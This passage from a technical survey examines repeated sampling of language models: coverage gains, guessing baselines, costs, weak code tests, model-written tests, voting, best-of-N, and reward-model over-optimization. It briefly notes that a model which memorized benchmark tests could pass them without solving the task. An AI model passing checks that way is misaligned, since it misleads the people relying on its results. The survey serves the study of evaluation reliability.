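For some models in the 2024 experiment, each doubling of the sample count added about the same amount to coverage over a wide range. Here the gains shrank as runs were added, with GPT-5 gaining 5.4 points from the second run and only 1.5 from the last sixteen. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and all of them failed. It estimated that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%, though it could not exclude very slow growth beyond that.

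A better model can match what an older one achieves with many samples. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of one part of the same problem set and 42% of the rest, close to what GPT-5 had solved across 32 runs. On the benchmark's hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the problems, and the standard GPT-5.4 needed ten runs to solve the same share.

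Agents also solve more tasks when given repeated attempts, at least over the first few. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks for agents that operate a computer, includes 29 game tasks. An agent built on GPT-6-Astra solved 11 of them on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. If the tasks were all equally hard, an agent that solved 38% on the first attempt would be expected to solve 76% within three, but this one solved 62%. The exact numbers are uncertain with so few tasks, but a shortfall is expected if some tasks are harder than others.

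Weak models may gain little from extra attempts. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved barely more tasks in a computer terminal with 16 attempts than with one. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on examples of such work solved 63% of the tasks within 16 attempts, and it was still improving with more attempts after the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B had begun to level off.

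Training can also raise first-attempt accuracy while lowering coverage over many attempts. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes this as a recurring result of imitation training on worked solutions and of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Such training makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning it was rewarded for, so its samples may become less varied. The model with the best single-attempt score may therefore not be the best one to sample a thousand times.

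An agent can also use extra computing on one long attempt instead of several short ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task. They compared ways of dividing the same total number of tokens. Separate attempts helped most on medical and general-knowledge questions that the models answered without tools, and least on tasks such as software engineering, where an agent builds up files and results as it works and a new attempt has to start over.

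### Correct answers by guessing

Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a model with thousands of attempts can match the stored answer by luck. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) measured how much coverage could be due to luck. Its baseline submits the k most common answers in the MATH training set for every problem, without reading the problem.

Yona and colleagues applied the baseline to the same 128 problems that Brown and colleagues had used. With 1,000 guesses, it covered 73% of them, more than any of the Pythia models did. Brown and colleagues had reported that Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 attempts, which is still less than the baseline covered with a tenth as many guesses. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions with correct final answers from Pythia-12B, the best of the models below the baseline, and found that the reasoning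 was wrong in nine.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% with 1,000 samples, so it solved about nine-tenths of the problems that guessing missed. Most of that gain came from the first ten samples, since ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%. On a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, guessing from the list alone eventually beat the models.

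The baseline has two advantages over a model: its 1,000 guesses are all different, while a model often repeats itself, and it uses knowledge of which answers are common in this dataset. Even so, it shows that a rising coverage curve is weak evidence of mathematical ability when there are few possible answers. There is some evidence of real reasoning by stronger models on easier problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that matched the stored answers on GSM8K, and judged the reasoning valid in 96. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, they judged 11 valid, and 3 of the other 4 were for a problem whose stored answer was wrong.

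The objection applies much less to code and formal proofs, since nobody can list the thousand most common programs and expect one to pass. It also doesn't explain the FrontierMath results, because the answers there are typically large integers or complicated expressions. And a list of 1,000 common answers doesn't help a user find the solution without an answer key.

### What one more sample costs

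The main cost of a sample is computing, and it grows with the size of the model and the number of tokens. Brown and colleagues approximate the arithmetic operations per token as

2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × token dimension × context length)

Here the token dimension is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and the context length is the amount of text so far. The totals include the prompt once and the output once per candidate, because candidates for the same problem can share the work of processing the prompt.

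Sharing one reading of the prompt among all candidates saves more time when the prompt is long. Meir and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Llama-3.1-8B, on one type of Nvidia chip, took about 29 milliseconds to read a 128-token prompt and 22 milliseconds to write each token of output. Rereading that prompt for every candidate would add about as much time per candidate as writing one token. Sharing saves much more for an agent that reads long files and writes short edits.

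With enough hardware, a server can generate all the candidates in parallel, so the user waits about as long as the slowest one takes. Sampling one at a time and stopping at the first one that passes the check uses fewer samples but takes longer on hard problems. Brown and colleagues note that chatbot servers often process small batches to keep replies fast. A program that needs 1,000 candidates can use larger batches, which use more of the chips' capacity and lower the cost of each sample.

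The best choice of model can depend on whether the aim is to limit computation, money or time. Iyengar represents all three with the formula parameters^γ × output tokens, using a different γ for each. For outputs of equal length, one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as 8.8 samples from an 8-billion-parameter model (γ = 1). It costs as much as 4.6 samples at typical per-token prices (γ = 0.7), and takes as long to generate as 3.0 samples if the larger model runs on suitably larger hardware (γ = 0.5).

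Running the oracle also takes compute. Iyengar counts a call to a language-model judge as one generation, which doubles the number of generations counted per candidate, and counts running tests as zero. Counting tests as zero is reasonable for a few tests of a short function, but less so for whole codebases. The SWE-bench Lite experiment produced up to 75,000 patches to test, and because 34 issues had unreliable tests, Brown and colleagues ran the tests for those issues 11 times per patch, for a total of up to 160,000 test-suite runs.

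### Cheap models and strong models

Brown and colleagues compared five attempts by a cheap model with one attempt by each of two expensive ones, using the same agent software and 2024 API prices. The last column below is the total cost divided by the number of issues solved.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Price per attempt | Total for 300 issues | Issues solved | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
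| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | $10.80 | 29.62% | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | $39 | 24.00% | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | $51 | 26.70% | $0.64 |

The cheap model solved more issues for less than a third of the money. But its 29.62% is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one of the five patches passes the benchmark's hidden tests. Someone with a new issue wouldn't have those tests and would need their own check to choose a patch. That check would have to pick a correct patch for 81% of the issues where one existed to match GPT-4o, and for 90% to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table also leaves out the cost of running any check and the time a programmer might spend choosing between patches, which a single attempt doesn't require.

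Which model size does better with the same amount of computing also depends on the task. The smaller Llama 3 model always had higher coverage than the larger one on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean problems, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests. Sampling a small model more often is worthwhile only if its solve rates on the hard problems are not too far below those of the large one.

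The dollar amounts in the table are badly out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell by 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. In early 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test at PhD level, cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The decline slows over time, from 66% per quarter just after a model first reaches a score to 32% per quarter two years later.

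The expected spending per correct answer, or the price of an attempt divided by the solve rate, is a more direct measure for repeated sampling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that this "cost-of-pass" fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH 500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, but only 3.23-fold per year on the harder 2024 AIME. Neither measure includes the cost of finding the correct answer among the wrong ones.

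Whether to sample a cheap model many times or a strong model once depends on the ratio between their prices and on their solve rates. Falling prices don't settle the choice, because they make every strategy cheaper. Agents also now write so much more that difficult tasks can cancel out the savings. At the limits that McFadyen and colleagues set for software engineering, five attempts at one task could use 150 million tokens.

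### Spending a fixed budget on many problems

A company wants to solve as many issues in its software backlog as its budget allows. If it works on each issue until it is solved, one nearly impossible issue can use up the whole budget, because difficulty is so uneven. If the exponent b is below 1, as in both cases above, the average number of attempts needed to solve a random problem is infinite.

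Meir and colleagues propose "reset-and-discard" instead. The program attempts every problem once, drops the ones solved according to the oracle, and repeats this with the rest until the budget runs out. They prove that, without advance information about which problems are hard, no other way of ordering independent attempts solves more problems on average. This is because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next attempt succeeds half the time on a new problem but only a tenth of the time on one with eight failed attempts. The program should therefore always try the unsolved problem with the fewest failures next.

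They tested this on the SWE-bench Lite runs that Brown and colleagues had released, keeping the 266 issues with reliable tests. To solve 5% of the issues, working on one issue at a time took 3,340 attempts on average, and reset-and-discard took 95. To solve 25%, the numbers were 16,165 and 922. Over the range they examined, reset-and-discard cut the number of attempts by a factor of 17 to 36 and the dollar cost by a factor of 18 to 38.

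These savings are large partly because the comparison is with a program that keeps attempting each issue until it succeeds. A program that attempts each issue up to five times, stopping at the first success, makes the same attempts as five rounds of reset-and-discard and solves the same issues. Reset-and-discard is better when the budget runs out partway or when the right limit per issue isn't known in advance.

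Meir and colleagues also compared dollar costs across models on HumanEval. Llama-3.1-8B with reset-and-discard cost less than Llama-3.3-70B or gpt-oss-20b at every level of coverage, but the two larger models were run on one problem at a time, so the comparison mixes the effects of model and method. They recommend running the small model first and sending only the unsolved problems to a larger one, which again relies on the oracle to identify the solved problems.

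A faulty oracle sometimes accepts a wrong answer, which removes the problem from the pool before it is solved. In a simulation on HumanEval, Meir and colleagues set the false acceptance and false rejection rates to 8% each, and counted a problem as solved only if the accepted answer was truly correct. After 164 attempts, one per problem on average, reset-and-discard had solved 59% of the problems, compared with 64% with a perfect oracle. Working on one problem at a time had solved 26%, compared with 9% with a perfect oracle, because false acceptances let it move on from problems where it would otherwise have been stuck. After 820 attempts, both methods had solved about 81%, while reset-and-discard with a perfect oracle had solved 88%.

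## Controlled experiments on code: weak tests graded by stronger tests

Meir and colleagues chose their oracle's error rates for a simulation. Measuring a real oracle's error rates requires a second, better check of the same programs. Short programming tasks suit this well because a researcher can easily add hundreds of tests to each one. Usually, the benchmark's original tests act as the oracle, and a much larger test suite is the reference check. The larger suite doesn't affect which program the oracle accepts. A program that passes the original tests but fails the larger suite counts as a false acceptance.

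### Where the extra tests come from

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built HumanEval+ with a tool called EvalPlus. HumanEval has 9.6 tests per task on average, and HumanEval+ has 764. EvalPlus also covers MBPP, another set of short Python problems, where it raises the average from 3 tests to 105, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026). EvalPlus produces the tests in four steps:

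1. ChatGPT reads the task's reference solution and some existing test inputs, and proposes new inputs that might expose mistakes.
2. A program makes many small changes to these inputs. It adds 1 to a number, for example, or repeats an item in a list.
3. Conditions attached to each task filter out invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the function requires a positive one.
4. The reference solution runs on every remaining input, and its output becomes the expected answer.

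ChatGPT supplies only the inputs and the reference solution supplies the expected answers, so a wrong expected answer comes from a mistake in the reference solution. Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong.

One HumanEval task is to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorts the elements but then converts them to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The resulting order happens to be correct on the original inputs but is wrong on an added input with the numbers 6, 8 and 1.

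Across 26 models, the extra tests lowered scores by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of samples. They also changed rankings. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+.

The number of tests matters less than the choice of inputs. Liu and colleagues selected a subset that averages 16 tests per task and catches wrong programs about as well as the full suite. They kept tests that ran otherwise untested parts of the code, exposed planted bugs or caught wrong programs written by other models.

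### Weak models with unlimited samples

Stroebl and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on HumanEval and MBPP, with the larger EvalPlus test suites as the reference check. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna-7B, to GPT-4o. For each task, the researchers took the programs that passed the original tests and calculated the share that also passed the larger suite. The accuracy ceiling is the average of these shares across tasks.

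The ceiling rose almost linearly with a model's single-attempt accuracy, and this held across model families. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so when these tests are used to select among their samples, no number of samples can match one sample from GPT-4o.

In Stroebl and colleagues' simplified model with easy and hard tasks, Llama 3.1 8B solves 56% of HumanEval tasks on a single attempt. Unlimited sampling raises this to about 72%, and the other 28% of tasks end with a wrong program that passed the tests. Llama 3.1 8B therefore can't match a model that solves more than 72% of the tasks on one attempt, even with unlimited sampling.

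This limit depends on the tests as much as on the models. If HumanEval+ were also the check that accepted programs, the measured ceiling would be 100% on every task where the model ever writes a correct program. Most of the wrong programs that passed came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. More than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks than overall.

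For some tasks, a weak model produced no program that passed the original tests, so its exact ceiling is uncertain. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, still had many such tasks after 1,000 samples on each. Stroebl and colleagues calculated an upper bound by assuming that any accepted program on these tasks would be right, and a lower bound by assuming that it would be wrong.

They also removed 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the larger suite but failed the original tests. Removing these tasks made little difference to the results, but it means that the oracle in this experiment has no false rejections by construction. They dropped another 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests, whichever model wrote it, failed the larger suite. The main cause was a fault in how the MBPP+ software compared large numbers.

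### When wrong answers carry a penalty

In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues measured how many samples are worth drawing if a wrong answer does harm. For each HumanEval task, a program checked up to K of 200 stored candidates in random order and returned the first one that passed the original tests, or nothing if none passed. A correct answer earned 1 point, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the run. They repeated this with 1,000 random orders and averaged the score for every K up to 200.

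At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a large enough penalty, the best choice for a weak model was not to attempt the tasks at all. These results ignore the cost of computing, which would be a reason to stop even earlier in practice.

The models differed widely at low penalties. The error share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best limits on attempts were much higher. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference. GPT-4o's score hardly changed with the number of samples, because it solves most HumanEval tasks almost every time.

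### What the accepted errors look like

Stroebl and colleagues read ten randomly chosen programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Some contained plain mistakes. For example, a program by Code Llama 7B sorts number words but drops duplicates, so "one one two" becomes "one two". Another was correct but too slow for large inputs, exceeding the time limit of one second or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever was longer.

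Other cases are debatable. One task asks for all words of at least four characters in a string. GPT-3.5's program splits the string at spaces, so it returns "long." with the full stop attached, while the expected output in the larger suite is "long". The task description doesn't mention punctuation. Another program raises an error on an empty list, where the expected output is an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks are ambiguous about such cases. They expect this to affect weak and strong models about equally, but did not test it. If so, ambiguity inflates the error counts but doesn't change the comparison between models much.

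They also checked whether wrong programs that passed the original tests are harder to read. They asked models to follow one of four guidelines: name variables in camelCase, name them in snake_case, keep lines and functions short, or comment every line. They drew 50 programs per task for each guideline. For every model and guideline, programs that passed only the original tests broke the guideline more often than programs that passed both suites.

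This difference could reflect the tasks as well as the programs. Wrong accepted programs come mostly from harder tasks, which may need longer programs, and a longer program has more chances to break a naming rule. Comparing right and wrong programs for the same task would separate the two explanations. If the difference remained, an automated style check, which takes little compute, could help choose among candidates that pass the tests.

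### Mistakes by stronger models pass more often

Using the same HumanEval programs, Iyengar found that weaker models have a larger share of errors among their accepted answers, but stronger models have a higher false acceptance rate. The rank correlation between accuracy and false acceptance rate was 0.97 across 17 models. On MBPP it was 0.95 across ten models, and the models on CodeContests followed the same order.

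The odds formula connects the two measures. If the tests accept every correct program, passing them multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f. Iyengar's rates of 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o give factors of 67 and 3.2, respectively. The solve rates in the table below are illustrative assumptions.

| Generator and assumed solve rate | Odds of being correct before the tests | Factor from passing | Odds after passing | Error share among accepted answers |
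|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 10% | 0.11 to 1 | 67 | 7.4 to 1 | 12% |
| GPT-4o, 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 3.2 | 18 to 1 | 5% |
| GPT-4o on harder tasks, 10% | 0.11 to 1 | 3.2 | 0.36 to 1 | 74% |

The first two rows show how both findings can hold. GPT-4o's wrong answers pass the weak tests about 20 times as often as Vicuna-7B's, but its odds of being right are about 50 times as high. With these numbers, GPT-4o's accepted answers are more reliable than Vicuna-7B's as long as GPT-4o solves more than about 70% of the tasks.

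The third row shows that a strong model can stop being safer when it is used on harder tasks, and people use better models for harder work. On tasks that GPT-4o solves only a tenth of the time, three-quarters of its accepted answers would be wrong if its false acceptance rate stayed at 31%. That rate could well be different on harder tasks, but a low share of wrong answers on easy tasks is no evidence about the share on hard ones.

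A likely reason for the rise in false acceptances is that a strong model's mistakes more often occur on unusual inputs, which a short test suite tends to leave out. Weak models often write programs that crash or solve the wrong problem, and almost any test detects those failures.

Faults in the larger test suite could also contribute. If it wrongly rejects correct programs on some task, a strong model will often write a correct program that passes the original tests but is counted as a false acceptance. Iyengar's MBPP data cover 399 tasks, the size of MBPP+ before its makers removed 21 broken tasks. If the data include those tasks, they could exaggerate the trend on MBPP, but they do not explain the similar trend on HumanEval.

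### Unstable tests and rejected solutions

Larger projects have problems that are rare in short functions, such as flaky tests. Brown and colleagues found flaky tests for 34 issues on SWE-bench Lite, 25 of them from the web framework Django. For 30 of the 34 issues, even the reference patch sometimes failed.

In other cases, the instability came from the patch. Two issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference patches sorted the elements before using them, but some model-written patches did not, so they passed only on runs where the order happened to be right.

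Repeated sampling makes unstable tests more harmful because every candidate gets its own chance to pass by luck. Suppose a wrong patch passes 10% of the time. If the generator writes 20 such patches and the oracle runs each once, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes.

Brown and colleagues tested each patch 11 times and used the majority result. The table below compares this rule with a single test run and with a stricter rule, assuming the runs are independent.

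| Chance of passing one run | Accepted after one run | Accepted by a majority of 11 runs | Accepted only if all 11 runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.97% | 31% |

The majority rule works well if the patch is correct and the tests occasionally fail for other reasons, as in the last row. It also rejects patches that rarely pass. But it accepts most patches that work 60% of the time, which a user would probably consider broken. Requiring 11 passes would reject those, along with most correct patches whose tests are slightly unstable. A program can avoid this problem by first running the tests repeatedly on code known to be good, where any failure must come from the tests or the environment.

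When Brown and colleagues left out all 34 issues, coverage rose with the number of samples in much the same way, so the unstable tests do not explain their main result.

A more basic fault of the CodeContests tests is that, on 35 problems, they reject solutions that the dataset lists as correct. To pass on these problems, a program must be correct and also produce the particular output the tests expect, so extra samples may succeed partly by happening to match the expected format. The benchmark score then understates how many problems the model can solve, and the oracle selects for a format that users didn't ask for.

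### Tests written by the model itself

All of these experiments rely on tests that people wrote or on a reference solution. Someone with a new programming task usually has neither. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the same model write both the programs and the tests:

1. The model writes many programs for the task, such as 100 on HumanEval.
2. The model then sees the task description with an empty function and writes tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output.
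3. A computer runs every program on every test and groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The method returns a program from the group with the highest score.

If two programs both pass the same three tests, their group scores 6 (two programs times three tests), which beats the 4 scored by a lone program that passes four tests. The score counts both programs and tests because many of the model's tests have wrong expected outputs, so passing the most tests doesn't show that a program is correct. The method assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples, and that wrong programs seldom agree with one another by chance.

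For the model code-davinci-002, the last column below gives the share of the gap between a single attempt and full coverage that CodeT closed.

| Benchmark | Programs per task | Single attempt | CodeT | Coverage | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% | 42% |
| MBPP | 100 | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 36% |
| APPS, introductory | 50 | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% | 23% |
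| APPS, competition | 50 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% | 4% |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% | 11% |

CodeT helped on every benchmark, but it closed much less of the gap on hard problems. When correct programs are rare, they form small groups, and a model that often fails to solve a problem is also likely to often predict the wrong outputs. On HumanEval, CodeT beat AlphaCode's grouping method, which ignores expected outputs and reached 55.1%. Chen and colleagues graded HumanEval with its original tests, so some programs counted as correct would probably fail HumanEval+.

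*CVeDRL* (2026), which trains a model to write tests, derives conditions under which generated tests can identify correct programs. It finds that the tests must be more reliable when there are more candidates to choose from.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates two reasons why selection with generated tests falls short. It applies CodeT to as many as 500 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then calculates how well an ideal selection rule could do if it knew only which generated tests each program passed. Even this rule cannot distinguish a correct program from a wrong one that passes exactly the same tests.

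| Benchmark | CodeT | Ideal rule, same tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, the selection rule and the tests account for roughly equal parts of the loss. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve many software libraries, the tests account for 18.6 of the 25.6 points lost. A better way of counting votes cannot recover those 18.6 points, because correct and wrong programs often behave identically on every generated test. Recovering them would require tests that better distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, or some other kind of evidence.

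Generating the tests also takes a lot of computing. For its comparison with CodeT, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used up to 500 generated tests per problem on HumanEval+ but reduced this to 100 on LiveCodeBench, because writing tests for the longer problems there takes much more computing. With 100 candidates and 500 tests, selecting a program for one small function can take 50,000 test runs.

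### When programs and tests share a mistake

CodeT's independence assumption fails when the programs and the tests share a mistake about the task. If a prompt wrongly suggests that the input list is always sorted, for example, the model may generate many programs that rely on sorted input and tests that contain only sorted lists. The wrong programs then form a large group that passes every test.

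*Verification Trap* (2026) adds false premises to programming tasks while leaving the goal and the hidden tests unchanged. The false premises made the first sample less accurate and widened the gap between the selected program and the best available one. The generated tests contained fewer inputs that would expose the mistake. Sampling more programs or more tests did not solve the problem as long as the final choice depended on the same biased tests. Using evidence produced separately from the false premise recovered correct programs that the ordinary method had missed.

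In terms of the formula, a shared misunderstanding raises f sharply on the affected tasks, while f may stay low everywhere else.

### Choosing among patches for real codebases

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) applied model-written tests to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that human annotators had judged solvable and fairly tested. For each issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten patches, each with its own test script. The script was supposed to reproduce the reported problem, failing on the original code and passing once the patch was in place. The model could revise both the patch and the script in response to the results, for up to eight rounds.

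The system then ran all ten scripts on all ten patches and kept the three patches that passed the most scripts, preferring shorter patches in a tie. The model compared these three and could write new tests to tell them apart. It was given each patch's results on the new tests before choosing.

| Selection method | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Random patch | 45.8% |
| Model chooses from all ten patches | 52.0% |
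| Patch that passes the most scripts | 53.0% |
| Model chooses from the top three | 55.6% |
| Model chooses from the top three, with new tests | 57.4% |
| Coverage | 69.8% |

The full method closed 48% of the gap between a random choice and coverage, while counting passed scripts alone closed 30%. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked better than using either alone. The final selection step took 5.8% of the $2,292 spent on the 500 issues, and writing the initial tests took another 19.2%. Some of the spending on tests would have been necessary anyway, because they also helped the model improve its patches.

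Ehrlich and colleagues then used the last step to choose among five patches per issue, one from their own system and one from each of four leading systems. The chosen patches resolved 66.2% of issues, compared with 62.8% for the best single system and 60.9% for a random choice. Coverage was 80.8%, so the step closed only 27% of the gap between random choice and coverage. Each patch was already its own system's final choice, so the wrong ones may have been harder to spot.

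The system did not use each codebase's existing tests when choosing a patch. Those tests could have caught patches that fixed the reported issue but broke something else, so 48% is not the limit for this approach.

### From small functions to real software

EvalPlus relies on HumanEval's functions having clear inputs and outputs, and on each having a reference solution that gives the expected output for any valid input. It can grade an experiment on old tasks, but it cannot check outputs for a new task, since anyone who had the reference solution would not need to generate another one. In this respect, the experiments with model-written tests are closer to practical use.

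Extra inputs also test only what a function returns. A patch to a real codebase can produce the right return value and still slow down another component, expose private data or duplicate existing code. HumanEval+ would miss such faults no matter how many inputs it contained. SWE-bench's hidden tests can miss them too, so a project's maintainers might reject some of the patches that CodeMonkeys counts as resolved.

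These error rates do not transfer to other settings. The 25% false acceptance rate is for programs written by Llama 3.1 8B and checked with HumanEval's roughly ten tests per task. A mature project may have thousands of tests, which could make the rate far lower, or it may have none that cover a new feature's behaviour.

The models in the main experiment are also old, and GPT-4o is the strongest. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its tasks and tests during training. Stroebl and colleagues did not examine how this affects their results. A model that has memorized the original tests could pass them without solving the general problem, which would raise f. A model that has memorized the reference solutions would look more reliable than it is on new work.

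## Controlled experiments with votes, reward models and language-model judges

Programmers can run some tests on code, but a mathematics word problem or a science question usually has no tests to run. The oracle then has to be a vote among the candidates, a reward model or a language model acting as judge. To measure how well these oracles select candidates, researchers use benchmark questions with stored answers, which they hide from the oracle and use as the reference check.

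Brown and colleagues tried three selection methods on the 10,000 solutions they had sampled for each of their MATH problems. Majority voting returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N returns the answer from the solution that a reward model scores highest. Weighted voting adds up the reward-model scores behind each final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three had levelled off by about 100 samples.

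### What a vote can find

A vote returns the most common answer among the samples, and with more samples this is more likely to be the answer the generator gives most often. Suppose a generator has two possible answers to a problem and gives the correct one 60% of the time. A majority of 11 samples is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If the generator gives the correct answer only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 25% and 2%. As N grows, the accuracy of a vote therefore approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most common one. Iyengar cites earlier work showing that more votes can lower accuracy on a mix of easy and hard problems.

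Voting selects the most common answer, even if it falls short of a majority. A correct answer that appears in 10% of samples can win if the wrong answers are scattered over dozens of numbers, but it loses if a single wrong answer appears in 15%. Drawing more samples, even 10,000, makes that loss more certain. The coverage that Brown and colleagues gained after the first 100 samples came mostly from problems that the generator solves about 1% of the time or less, and answers that rare almost never win the vote.

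Voting still does much better than a single sample. Iyengar found that a majority vote over the same released samples levelled off near 43%, compared with 27% for an average single attempt. The gain comes from problems where the correct answer is the most common one but doesn't appear in every sample, and a hundred samples give nearly all of the gain.

### Choosing the highest score

A reward model scores each solution separately, so it could in principle pick out a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 samples. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) cites this as an advantage of a strong scoring model over a vote. But to be chosen, that solution must outscore the 9,999 others. With many candidates, the result depends on which solutions get the highest scores, and a model that is accurate on average may still be wrong about those.

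Iyengar's formula for best-of-N makes this precise. If the scores fall into bands, then

P(correct answer) = sum over bands of [P(the highest score falls in the band) × share of the band's candidates that are correct]

The first factor is R^N − Q^N, where R is the probability that one candidate scores in the band or below it, and Q is the probability that it scores below it. As N grows, the highest score almost always falls in the top band, so the accuracy ceiling is the fraction of candidates in that band that are correct. The invented counts below are for 1,000 candidates from a generator with a 20% solve rate.

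| Score band | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| High | 118 | 22 | 84% |
| Medium | 60 | 190 | 24% |
| Low | 20 | 580 | 3% |

This oracle is good overall, but it overrates a few wrong solutions. Best-of-N is right 66% of the time with 10 samples and 70% with 20. Its accuracy drops to 44% with 100 samples, because an overrated solution usually has the highest score, and is back to 20% with 1,000. A program that took the first candidate in either of the upper two bands would be right 80% of the time, after an average of fewer than seven samples.

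Extreme scores matter in real data too. Iyengar forecast best-of-N success on SWE-Bench Verified, where a language model scored an agent's patches without running them. The forecast was about 5 points too high when it used the observed extreme scores, and about 7 points too low when it used a bell curve for them. Pooling patches from all issues also made the scores look more informative than they were for selection, which only compares patches for the same issue. A random correct patch outscored a random wrong one 79% of the time in the pooled data but 75% of the time within a single issue, because the model gave generally higher scores on easy issues.

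Weighted voting is a compromise between majority voting and best-of-N. One overrated solution cannot outweigh many others that agree on another answer. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) tested it on the 2024 AIME with two generators of 1.5 billion parameters. With eight or more samples per problem, weighted voting beat both other methods. However, it still plateaus, as the results on MATH show.

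### When more samples make the choice worse

Researchers call the decline in the example over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, were the first to measure it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. A small model then scored n outputs, and the gold model graded the one with the highest score.

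As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. The gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each small reward model, and d measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from what the generator usually writes. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. Because d grows slowly, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000, reaching the decline can take a huge number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

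Gold scores rose with larger reward models and with more training comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

Quality can keep rising with more samples even when the oracle is noisy. In the simplest model, true quality and the oracle's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. For this model, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that, at every N, best-of-N gains r times as much as it would with a perfect oracle. With r = 0.5, it takes about 31 candidates to match what a perfect oracle achieves with four. For quality to decline, the oracle must have a worse flaw than noise, such as systematically overrating one kind of wrong answer.

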